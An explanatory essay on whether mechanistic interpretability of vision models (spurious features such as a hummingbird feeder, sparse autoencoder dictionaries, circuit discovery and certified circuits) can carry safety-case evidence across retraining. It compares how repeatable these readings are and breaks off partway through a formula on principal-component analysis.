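# Mechanistic understanding of vision models as evidence for assurance after retraining

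## Why retraining weakens the evidence that a vision model is safe

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns an answer about what it shows, such as the name of an object, the position of a runway, or the street corner where a robot is standing. Engineers usually retrain such a model when new data comes in, when the cameras change, or when users report a mistake. Each retraining changes the model in ways nobody wrote down, so evidence that the old model was safe may not apply to the new one.

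Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps by which a model recognises something, is one proposed way to carry some of that knowledge forward. If researchers know these steps, they may be able to predict where the model will go wrong and check whether the same steps are still there after an update. Judging this proposal requires a rough understanding of how a model gets from pixels to an answer.

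### From an image to an answer

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, so a small 224 by 224 picture is a list of about 150,000 numbers. The model passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function and sends the result on. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. The numbers that move between layers are called activations, and they differ from image to image.

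The older of the two common designs, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the pixels, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier filters. The other design, the vision transformer, cuts the picture into patches and handles them much as a language model handles words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it directly to image classification. The small transformer in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and converts every patch into a list of 384 numbers. The model adds a code for each patch's position and processes one extra list, the class token, along with the patches. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between the lists, so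 by the end the list for a patch of red plastic also contains information about a bird next to it.

The activations near the end of the network form an embedding, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that summarises the image. In a transformer, the embedding is often the final state of the class token. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction in this space that responds to one recognisable property of the image, such as a wheel or written text. A mechanism is the set of features a model uses to recognise something, together with the way it combines them.

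A classifier turns the embedding into class scores with one last layer. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, the score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

where $w_k$ is a list of weights belonging to that class and $b_k$ is a constant. The class with the highest score is the answer. Other models have no fixed list of classes and compare embeddings with each other. A place recogniser compares the embedding of the current camera image with those of stored photographs of known places; a model trained on images and text together compares it with the embedding of a phrase like "a photo of a hummingbird". The result is a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and the model reports the best match or any match above a threshold.

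### The hummingbird and the feeder

A classifier can recognise hummingbirds partly by the red feeder beside them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports this example from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, and part of one is visible in another 15%. Training strengthens the classifier's reliance on any feature that raises the correct label's score on the training images, as the feeder does.

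Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish between correlated, spurious and harmful features. A feature is correlated with a class when the two often appear together but neither implies the other. It becomes spurious once the classifier uses it to predict that class, which isn't necessarily harmful, since people use context too. A spurious feature is harmful when it is enough to make the classifier predict the class even if the object itself, such as a bird, is not in the picture.

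Suppose the embedding is a sum of features, which is a common working assumption. A feature with direction $d$, present in an image with strength $a$, then adds $a\,(w_k \cdot d)$ points to the score of class $k$. In an invented example that ignores the constant, suppose the bird's own features (beak, wings, throat) add 6 points to the hummingbird score, the feeder adds 4, and the best rival class scores 3 on every photograph. A bird at a feeder scores 10 and a bird on a branch scores 6, so the classifier gets both right. An empty feeder scores 4, which still beats 3, so the classifier wrongly labels it a hummingbird.

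### What a safety case rests on

That last error is a false positive, a report that an object or place is present when it is not. It hardly matters in a birdwatching app. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example, in which a car on a British motorway detects a 30 mph speed sign. Such signs are unlikely on motorways, so the car's GPS position is a reason to treat the detection as false.

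How often false positives occur depends on the images as well as the model. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on. Fog or a new camera can cause it. If someone ran the hummingbird classifier on a garden centre's catalogue full of empty feeders, its error rate would jump even though its weights had not changed.

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe, and engineers usually document that confidence in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024) quotes a defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides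 a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

For the bird classifier, a small example might start with the claim that it reports a hummingbird in fewer than one in 1,000 photographs without one. The evidence is a test on 3,000 such photographs that produced no false positives. The argument is that if the true rate were one in 1,000 or higher, a test of this size would produce no false positives less than about 5% of the time. This holds only if the test photographs are a fair sample of those the classifier will be given and the tested model is the one in use. Distribution shift undermines the first condition, and retraining makes the second false because it changes the model.

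An engineer who edits ordinary software can often point to the changed lines and argue that the rest behaves as before. But retraining can alter millions of weights at once, and a reader can learn almost nothing about what the model will now do from a list of the differences. Picardi and colleagues point out that even small changes in the training data can affect a model unpredictably, so current practice calls for a full assessment and a new safety case each time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an evaluation made before an update describes "a previous snapshot". A model with a better average score can still fail on particular images that the old one got right, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, advises against deploying an update merely because its benchmark average went up.

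Rerunning the test after retraining replaces only part of the evidence in a real safety case. The test takes minutes with 3,000 stored photographs, so any more complex method has to be worth the extra effort. But the photographs cover only the situations that somebody thought of or happened to collect, and the safety case also draws on evidence that nobody can reproduce overnight: field trials, months of operation, hazards revealed by incidents, and alarm thresholds that engineers tuned to the old model's activations.

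Researchers are therefore interested in letting a new model keep some of the old one's evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim can carry over to a changed system. Picardi and colleagues propose "transfer assurance", which keeps some parts of the safety case fixed and reassesses others. They wrote in 2023 that they did not yet have a strategy for doing this with incrementally trained models.

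### How much an update changes

Retraining here means any update that changes the deployed model through learning, and these updates differ greatly. The mildest replaces only the output layer. Engineers freeze everything up to the embedding and learn new values of $w_k$ and $b_k$, so every photograph keeps the same embedding. The feeder direction remains, and anyone with access to the weights can calculate whether it now adds 4 points or 1 to the hummingbird score.

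Learned prompts also leave the original weights unchanged. Training adds a few input vectors that the model receives alongside its normal input. In a model that compares images with phrases, these vectors can replace words like "a photo of" in the text input. The image embeddings then stay the same and only the text embeddings change, such as the one for "hummingbird", so the update is much like a new output layer. If the vectors are added to the image patches instead, attention mixes them into every later layer, so the activations change even though the original weights don't.

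Full fine-tuning continues training from the old weights and can change all of them. How much they change depends on the new data, the size of the training steps and the number of steps. In the formula, the strength $a$, the direction $d$ and the class weights $w_k$ can all change together, so someone interpreting the new output layer can no longer assume that the old feeder direction still represents "feeder".

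Training from scratch discards the old weights and starts from random ones. A number called the random seed fixes those starting values and usually the order of the training images. Two runs on identical data with different seeds end in different weights, and the seventeenth number of one model's embedding has no particular relation to the seventeenth number of the other's. Someone therefore has to check again whether the new model uses feeders to recognise hummingbirds. New data may also make that shortcut less useful. If the training set included a few thousand images of empty feeders, labelled as something other than hummingbirds, relying on feeders would increase the model's training error.

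Changing the architecture can even change the size of the embedding, for example from 2,048 numbers in a convolutional network to 384 in a small transformer. Researchers then can't directly compare a direction in one embedding with a direction in the other. They have to match features in other ways, such as checking whether they respond to the same photographs.

This ordering ranks updates by how much of the network they change. It is a poor guide to how much the behaviour changes, because a new output layer trained on bad labels can ruin a good classifier, but it is a better guide to how much of the old analysis engineers can reuse. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that an update which keeps a component's interface intact may need only local checks, while a changed boundary between components can invalidate several later claims. The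 embedding is one such boundary. Picardi and colleagues similarly suggest that engineers may not need to repeat assurance work for the frozen parts of a model. Some caution is needed here, because in the hummingbird example a feeder feature that did no harm when it added 2 points becomes harmful if a new output layer gives it 4, even though the frozen layers have not changed.

### How a model scored and what it computes

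A second classifier might add 10 points for the bird's own features and none for the feeder. On a test set with hummingbirds and ordinary garden scenes but no empty feeders, it would get the same perfect score as the first, and the two models would differ only in how they arrive at it.

Behavioural evidence comes from running the model on a finite set of images and counting the outputs. Mechanistic evidence concerns the activations and weights that produce those outputs. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it goes beyond correlation and includes an intervention, such as removing the feeder direction from the embedding and checking that the hummingbird score drops by 4 points. Correlation is not enough because a direction that responds to feeders might still play no part in the model's answer.

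Valentin and colleagues argue that test data alone does not readily distinguish a model with a generalising mechanism from one that exploits a spurious correlation, and they cite an aviation software standard for the point that testing cannot show the absence of errors. Their argument holds for a test set that lacks images on which the two models would differ. Adding twenty images of empty feeders would immediately distinguish the two classifiers, but testers would have to know that feeders were what to add.

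Mechanistic evidence has its own weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may find one computation behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it, that the work is resource-intensive, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Valentin and colleagues concede that a full account of a modern network is infeasible, and look for necessary conditions for a model to be trustworthy. Retraining adds another problem because researchers, as with a test score, measured the mechanism in one set of weights. Without evidence that the mechanism survives the update, its description is as outdated as the old test score.

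### Three questions

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. That is a demanding definition and a useful one, since a persuasive picture of the model's insides does not satisfy it. For a model that engineers keep retraining, it leads to these questions:

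- Does the mechanism predict errors that nobody has yet observed?
- Does it persist through an update, or change in a way that someone can measure?
- Does it add anything to testing the new model directly?

A researcher who finds the feeder direction and the 4 points it adds to the hummingbird score can predict, before anyone tests one, that the model will label empty feeders as hummingbirds. Making the prediction first matters because people can find an explanation for almost any mistake they already know about. The prediction also has to be right about the cases where the model doesn't make the mistake. If another class scores 5 on feeders in a shop window, the model won't label those photographs as hummingbirds, and a researcher who predicted that it would has raised a false alarm.

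Suppose that after an update the bird adds 7 points and the feeder adds 2. An empty feeder now scores below the rival's 3, so the old warning is obsolete. If the update gives 5 and 5 instead, the warning matters more than before, even though the score on the original test set stays perfect. The feeder may also still add 4 points, but through a different direction in the embedding. A check that looks only along the old direction then finds nothing, and the false positives continue. A harmful mechanism that persists unchanged makes the safety case easier to write, because the list of known failures remains valid.

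The comparison with direct testing is the hardest of the three to pass. Once someone thinks to test for the feeder, they can collect 200 photographs of empty feeders and run every future version of the classifier on them, without any theory of its internals. Mechanistic work may have led to the discovery, but the photographs remain useful without it. After that, examining the internals is useful only if it finds errors the photographs miss, such as a new reliance on garden hoses learned from the latest training data, or finds the same errors with less work. A fair comparison would give the tester as many hours and images as the person examining the internals had.

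## How a recognition mechanism is read out of a vision model, and how repeatable the reading is

The hummingbird example gave the feeder's direction and its 4 points. With a real model, researchers have to recover both from activations whose individual numbers mean little on their own, and a second reading of the same model may differ somewhat from the first. A difference between the old model and the retrained one is therefore informative only if it is larger than the difference between two readings of the old one.

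### Windows, wheels and a car

Much of this work goes back to the car detector described in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The essay studied single units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, and the weights that connect them. It found that the network detects a car from its wheels and windows, and a dog's head from its eyes, snout, fur and tongue. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's notes on the essay, also lists the car's body.

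A unit here is one of the network's filters. It receives a map from each unit in the layer below, showing where that unit responded, and has a separate weight for each map at each position in its small field of view. Suppose one lower unit responds to car windows and another to wheels. A filter with positive weights for windows in its upper half and for wheels in its lower half will respond most strongly where windows sit above wheels. To read the mechanism, a researcher finds out what the lower units respond to and examines the weights. The researcher can also use this reading to predict mistakes. For example, a shop window with a row of bicycles in front of it might activate the same filter.

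Reading a model unit by unit has a limit, which the car example also shows. According to the same notes, InceptionV1 moves the car feature into superposition after this layer, spreading it over several units that also respond to other things, so none of them is a car detector. Superposition lets a network store more properties than it has units. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations instead of expecting each unit's activation to have its own meaning.

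### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions such that each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few of them. If $a_i$ is the activation vector for image or patch $i$, $d_j$ is the $j$-th direction and $z_{ij}$ is its strength, the task is to find directions and strengths that minimise

$$\sum_i \Big\lVert a_i - \sum_j z_{ij}\, d_j \Big\rVert^2$$

while allowing at most $K$ non-zero strengths for each $i$. The first part demands that the sum reconstruct the activation accurately, and the limit $K$ demands that it do so with few directions.

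The limit matters because a dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has numbers, so many different sums give the same activation. Take the activation $(3, 4)$ and a dictionary with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third. The sparse solution is 5 times the third, because it uses only one direction. Preferring sparse solutions assumes that the world contains many properties and any one image patch shows only a few of them.

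K-SVD, an older algorithm, solves the problem by alternating between two steps. It first holds the directions fixed and looks for the few that best reconstruct each activation. Then it updates the directions one at a time. For each direction, it gathers the activations that use it, subtracts what the other directions explain, and replaces the direction with the one that best fits the remainder. It repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

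A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to do the same job with two layers. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and turns the result into strengths, and the decoder multiplies the strengths by the directions to rebuild the activation. A TopK autoencoder enforces sparsity by keeping only the $K$ largest strengths. An older type adds a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats autoencoders, clustering and several classical methods as solutions to the same reconstruction problem under different constraints. In practice, autoencoders scale to large datasets more easily because they train in batches, like other neural networks. Fel and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet activations from several vision models. One of these, the vision transformer DINOv2, supplied over 250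 million patch activations per pass through the data. With 2,000 directions, a TopK autoencoder accounted for 89.5% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 67% and 55% for two classical methods.

None of this training uses the model's answers. The dictionary describes what the activations contain, which may include plenty that the classifier ignores.

### Naming a feature and testing it

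The training produces directions without labels, so researchers usually interpret a direction by collecting the images or patches where it is strongest and looking for what they have in common. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one direction that responded to the shadows of dogs and another that responded to barbers but not to their customers.

A name based on the images that produce the strongest responses is a hypothesis, because those images are a biased sample. A direction whose top fifty images all show red feeders may respond half as strongly to red flowers, which could be enough for a false positive. Feature visualisation does not depend on a collection of photographs. It starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. But the resulting picture is unlike a photograph, so the network may process it differently, and it also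 shows only the extreme of the unit's range. Such pictures are useful for suggesting names, but they are weak evidence that a name is correct.

Work on language models gives a further reason for caution, because it shows that a description can fit a feature well even when the network has learned no mechanism for the feature to be part of. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model, and on an untrained copy with random weights. An automatic procedure described each feature and then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Features from the random network could still get high scores.

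Ablation tests whether the model uses the feature. The researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation,

$$a' = a - z_j\, d_j$$

and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In the embedding, the class score falls by exactly the points that the feature had added, such as the feeder's 4. In an earlier layer, the later layers can respond in complicated ways, so the researcher has to measure the drop. Removing a contribution altogether may also produce activations that no real image would cause. A common alternative is to replace the contribution with its value from another image that lacks the property in question.

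### Tracing a class through a vision transformer

A dictionary lists parts but doesn't show how information passes between them. A circuit is meant to show this for one behaviour, using a small part of the network's computation graph that is enough to reproduce it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) presents Vi-CD, a method for finding such circuits in vision transformers.

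The nodes in Żukowska and colleagues' graph are the transformer's attention heads, which move information between patches, and its MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. Every node adds its output to a running sum, which later nodes read. An edge is the contribution of one node to a later one. Because contributions are simply added together, a researcher can alter one edge without touching anything else. To keep the number of edges manageable, they let all the heads in a layer share one input, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has roughly 2,000 edges.

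For each class, the researchers took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly. They paired each one with a copy in which software had removed the object and filled the hole with plausible background, a technique called inpainting. For example, a photograph of a zebra on grass was paired with a copy showing only the grass. The researchers ran the model on both images and stored what each node contributed in each run.

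Activation patching then mixes the two runs. If $x$ is the original photograph, $\tilde{x}$ is the inpainted one and $r_u$ is the contribution of node $u$, a later node $v$ receives

$$\sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Edges in the circuit carry the activations with the zebra, and all other edges carry those from the empty grass.

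The search starts with every edge in the circuit and tests them one at a time. If switching an edge to the inpainted activations hardly changes the score for "zebra", the method removes it permanently. Each decision therefore depends on the ones before it. When two edges carry much the same information, the method can remove the first one it tests because the other is still there, but it then has to keep the other.

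A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the model's performance remains when only the circuit works normally. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if

$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \epsilon$$

where $M(E)$ is the performance with all edges, $M(E_C)$ is the performance with the circuit alone, and $\epsilon$ is the loss one is willing to accept. They prune by the class score and judge the result by classification accuracy, so the search doesn't mark its own work.

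On ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD reached near-perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200 of the 2,000 counted above. The best competing method, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. Vi-CD takes more computing time, however, because it has to test each edge at least once.

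That is a compact description of how the model recognises zebras, but it can leave out shortcuts that matter for false positives. Inpainting removes only the object, so in a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, the bird disappears and the feeder stays. The edges that carry information about the feeder then have nearly the same activations in both runs. Patching them changes almost nothing, so the search removes them. They still pass on that information when someone tests the circuit, because the feeder is in the inpainted picture too. A circuit can therefore score well with help from a shortcut that it doesn't list.

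Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to get circuits for the object rather than its background. Someone looking for shortcuts would do the reverse, inpainting the feeder and leaving the bird. The method allows this, and they did something similar with misleading text on images. The text was the only difference between the two pictures, and suppressing its circuit made the model much harder to fool.

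The accuracy figure also comes only from images that contain the target class, so a zebra circuit that labelled every image a zebra would score very well. However, Żukowska and colleagues found that merging the circuits of two classes gives one that can tell the two apart without further training. At least for those pairs, this rules out the possibility that each circuit simply labels every image as its own class.

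### Reading the same model twice

To find out how repeatable their circuits are, Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images, on a model whose weights stayed fixed. They compared the results using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

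If two circuits of 200 edges each share 150 edges, they contain 250 distinct edges in total, so their similarity is 150/250, or 0.6. Two random selections of 200 edges out of 2,000 would share about 20, for a similarity of roughly 0.05.

The real circuits for one class had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, far above chance but well short of identical. Across the ten classes in this test, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for the same class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least reliable. Similarity rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128, so part of the variation comes from small samples.

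Żukowska and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to redundancy, since the model may have several overlapping routes to the same answer. They also note that small differences in early pruning decisions can add up. The two explanations are hard to separate because a search that removes edges one by one will choose arbitrarily between redundant routes. Either way, they suggest treating the result as a distribution of plausible circuits, which is probably the right approach after an update too.

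Suppose an engineer finds one zebra circuit in the old model and one in the fine-tuned model, and their similarity is 0.65. That score alone is not evidence that the mechanism changed, because two circuits found in the old model could differ by as much. To test for a change, the engineer would have to find perhaps 20 circuits in each model, using the same number of images, and compare the similarities between models with those within each model. If circuits from the same model average 0.7 and circuits from different models average 0.3, something has changed. This test works only when the nodes in the two models correspond, as they do after moderate fine-tuning but not after training from scratch.

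### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, and the most detailed measurements of it come from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

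In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, 30% of the features were shared across random seeds. For a much smaller model and a dictionary of about 33,000 features, the figure was 42%. When dictionaries for the smaller model were trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

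Some of the missing features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored well, yet the closest feature in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses. If vision dictionaries behave similarly, an engineer who trains a new dictionary after an update and finds no feeder feature in it has learned very little, because the feature could be missing even if the model had not changed.

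Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to study features that appear in some autoencoders but not others. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared nearly every time, and about 10% almost never did. More training reduced this unstable share until it levelled off at around 8%.

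The unstable features had different directions from seed to seed but lay in much the same subspace, meaning the set of all directions one can build by mixing a given few. Suppose three perpendicular directions in one dictionary stand for a feeder's red plastic, its metal hook and its perch. A second dictionary might contain a direction that mixes all three equally. Its cosine with each of the originals is $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58, so under the 0.7 rule it matches none of them. The second dictionary can still represent everything the first one could, as long as its other directions fill out the same three-dimensional space.

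To test whether this could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features. Most of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the autoencoders recovered these almost every time. The rest were crowded into a single plane and reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This makes the explanation plausible, though they say it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. It also suggests that, when comparing a model before and after an update, checking for the whole subspace would raise fewer false alarms than checking for one direction.

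In the same experiments, unstable features mattered little. Removing them did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their rarity. This is reassuring about average text but less so about rare mistakes. Unstable features were active on about 0.18% of words and word fragments, against 0.44% for stable ones. The hummingbird feeder is rarer still, at least partly visible in 30% of the images in one of ImageNet's thousand classes, or about 0.03% of the dataset. Images and word fragments aren't directly comparable, but if rarity also makes features unstable in vision models, the shortcuts behind unusual false positives would be among the hardest features to find twice.

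### Anchoring the dictionary to real images

For vision models, Fel and colleagues measured stability by pairing the features of two dictionaries and averaging their cosine similarities, without a threshold. On DINOv2, TopK autoencoders that differed only in their seed scored 0.54, and changing 5 or 10% of the training data gave similar results. As a rough interpretation, Fel and colleagues suggest that half the features stay and half are new. The average alone can't establish this, since it would also be 0.54 if every feature had moved by the same moderate amount. It also isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of features above a cut-off.

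Fel and colleagues' remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. An ordinary autoencoder can place a direction anywhere, including where no image has produced an activation. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each direction differ slightly from these averages.

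The relaxed version raised stability on DINOv2 from 0.54 to 0.93 and still explained 89.3% of the variance, almost as much as the TopK autoencoder. Some of the gain in stability may come from the dictionary's starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre, so two runs that use the same centres start with the same dictionary. A stricter test would recompute the clusters for each run.

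A repeatable method can still be wrong. One classical method had the same stability of 0.93 but accounted for only 55% of the variance. Fel and colleagues therefore ran two tests of whether the features correspond to anything. The first used collages of four objects, such as different gems, to check whether each kind of object got its own feature. For DINOv2, the relaxed version was right about 94% of the time, averaged over twelve such datasets, compared with 81% for the TopK autoencoder. The second test found the dictionary direction closest to each class's output weights, the $w_k$ of the hummingbird classifier. For a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, anchoring raised the average match in the largest dictionaries from 0.31 to 0.62. This suggests that the anchored features are closer to what the classifier uses, although ablation would be a more direct test.

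All of these comparisons are between repeated dictionaries for a model with fixed weights. Retraining changes the activations and therefore the cluster centres, so the 0.93 doesn't apply to a comparison between an old model and a new one. But the repeatability it measures does reduce the noise in such a comparison.

### Circuits with a guarantee

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) deal with the instability of circuits by voting across 1,000 runs of an existing method. That method scores each channel of a network (the output of one filter) by its relevance to a class and keeps the top fraction. For each run, they delete each of the class's 50 photographs with a probability of 60% and apply the method to those that remain. A channel enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than 95% of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. If it is absent from more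 than 95%, it is certified as outside. Otherwise, the voting procedure abstains and leaves the channel out of the circuit.

This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. If $\tau$ is the required share of votes and $p$ is the probability of deletion, then no addition, removal or replacement of up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

photographs can change a certified decision. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$ the fraction is 1.17, which rounds down to 1. So the main vision results carry a guarantee against changing one photograph out of 50. That is modest, though larger image sets can support larger values, and in tests on a language model the guarantee reached 59 changes. Saving intermediate results keeps the cost low, at about 2.4 seconds per class instead of 1.

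Anani and colleagues then set all other channels to zero and tested how well the circuits recognise their class on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on four shifted collections. The figures below are for ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and give the accuracy at the circuit size that worked best for each collection.

| Images | Whole model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
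| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (natural images chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, backgrounds and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred images) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits are better than the ordinary ones in every case, and they are also smaller. When Anani and colleagues searched for the circuits again using the shifted images, the certified ones generally overlapped more with the originals, except on ImageNet-O, where both kinds varied a lot. This may be the paper's most useful result for an engineer who has to tell a changed model from a changed set of photographs.

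The accuracies, such as a circuit's 94% on images where the whole model scores 7%, are hard to interpret because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. Removing the channels that support other classes makes the circuit's own class a more likely answer whatever the picture shows. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles. The table therefore doesn't measure false positives, except possibly in its last row, ImageNet-O, which Anani and colleagues describe as images of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. If so, no class name can be correct for them, and the 98% score might well be counting false positives as successes. The ImageNet row has a smaller problem, because the researchers used the same photographs to find the circuits.

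Anani and colleagues also looked at which channels the voting removes. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels on which the method abstained responded to people's hands and wrists. In a circuit for the African crocodile, the voting kept a channel for teeth and dropped one for birds. They present the certified circuit's cleaner account of the concept as an advantage, and it is one for someone who wants to know how a network represents watches.

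The discarded channels are the interesting ones for predicting false positives. The model still uses every channel, so a bare wrist might push the deployed classifier towards "digital watch" even though the circuit leaves the wrist out. The abstentions could serve as a list of channels to check, since a channel whose inclusion changes with the choice of photographs probably depends on something that only some of them show, as the feeder does. The guarantee covers changes to the photographs but assumes that the weights stay the same, so it doesn't extend to an updated model. After retraining, an engineer would have to run the procedure again on the new model and compare the abstentions as well as the certified channels.

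## Predicting an object recogniser's false positives from its mechanism

If a classifier's mechanism includes a feature that isn't part of the object, and that feature adds enough to the class score, the classifier should wrongly report the object in a picture that shows only the feature. Anyone with suitable photographs can check this, and researchers have done so for bird feeders, graffiti and, most thoroughly, written words.

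### How many points make a hummingbird

Take an invented photograph of an empty feeder. Suppose the feeder direction $d$ has a weight $w_k \cdot d$ of 2.5 in the hummingbird class, and its activation $a$ in this picture is 1.6. The feeder then contributes 2.5 × 1.6 = 4.0 points. If the best rival class scores 3.2 and nothing else in the picture affects the hummingbird score, the classifier reports a hummingbird by a margin of 0.8. In general, a false positive occurs when

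$$a\,(w_k \cdot d) + r > \max_{j \neq k} f_j(x)$$

where $r$ is everything else that counts towards or against the hummingbird, including the constant, and $f_j(x)$ is the score of rival class $j$.

Small changes to the picture can reverse the result. The rival class scores 3.2, so the feeder needs an activation of at least 1.28 to tie. A distant feeder with an activation of 1.2 contributes only 3.0 points and loses. A background that counts against hummingbirds, with $r = -1$, also lowers the score to 3.0. If a bee is sitting on the feeder and the bee class scores 5, the model should output "bee".

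The weight of 2.5 is the only one of these numbers that depends on the model alone. A researcher can learn from it that feeders are a risk, but not how many photographs of feeders the classifier will get wrong, because that depends on activations and rival scores, which vary between photographs. The mechanism is mainly useful for choosing which photographs to test.

A researcher who sees an empty feeder labelled "hummingbird" and traces the mistake to those 4.0 points has explained a known error, and subtracting the points repairs it. Predicting the error would mean identifying feeders as a problem before anyone had seen the mistake. A safety case needs prediction most, because engineers can already test for the errors they know about.

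### Baseballs, blue water and an apple

Some early work on the internals of vision models made predictions. *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mapped the activations of an image classifier and drew a picture for each region of the map. One picture associated with great white sharks looked like the stitching on a baseball. When the researchers added a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier labelled the image a great white shark.

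In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas described single units with short logical formulas, such as "water that is not blue". They used the formulas to choose what to paste into a photograph or alter in it to change the classifier's answer. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that CLIP might mistake a written name for the thing itself. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod.

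In each case the interpretation of the model came before the test picture, so these are predictions. But they are also demonstrations, and a few striking successes don't show how many other interpretations would have predicted errors that don't happen.

### A search through a thousand classes

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for such errors in every ImageNet class. For each class, they multiplied every number in the embedding by its class weight but didn't add up the results. With the network they used, this gave 2,048 separate contributions to the class score. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the contributions from the class's training photographs. A feeder that appears in only some hummingbird photographs produces this kind of variation.

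If $\psi_k(x)$ is the list of contributions for image $x$, $m_k$ the average list for the class and $v_l$ the $l$-th component, then the component adds

$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l \; v_l \cdot \big(\psi_k(x) - m_k\big)$$

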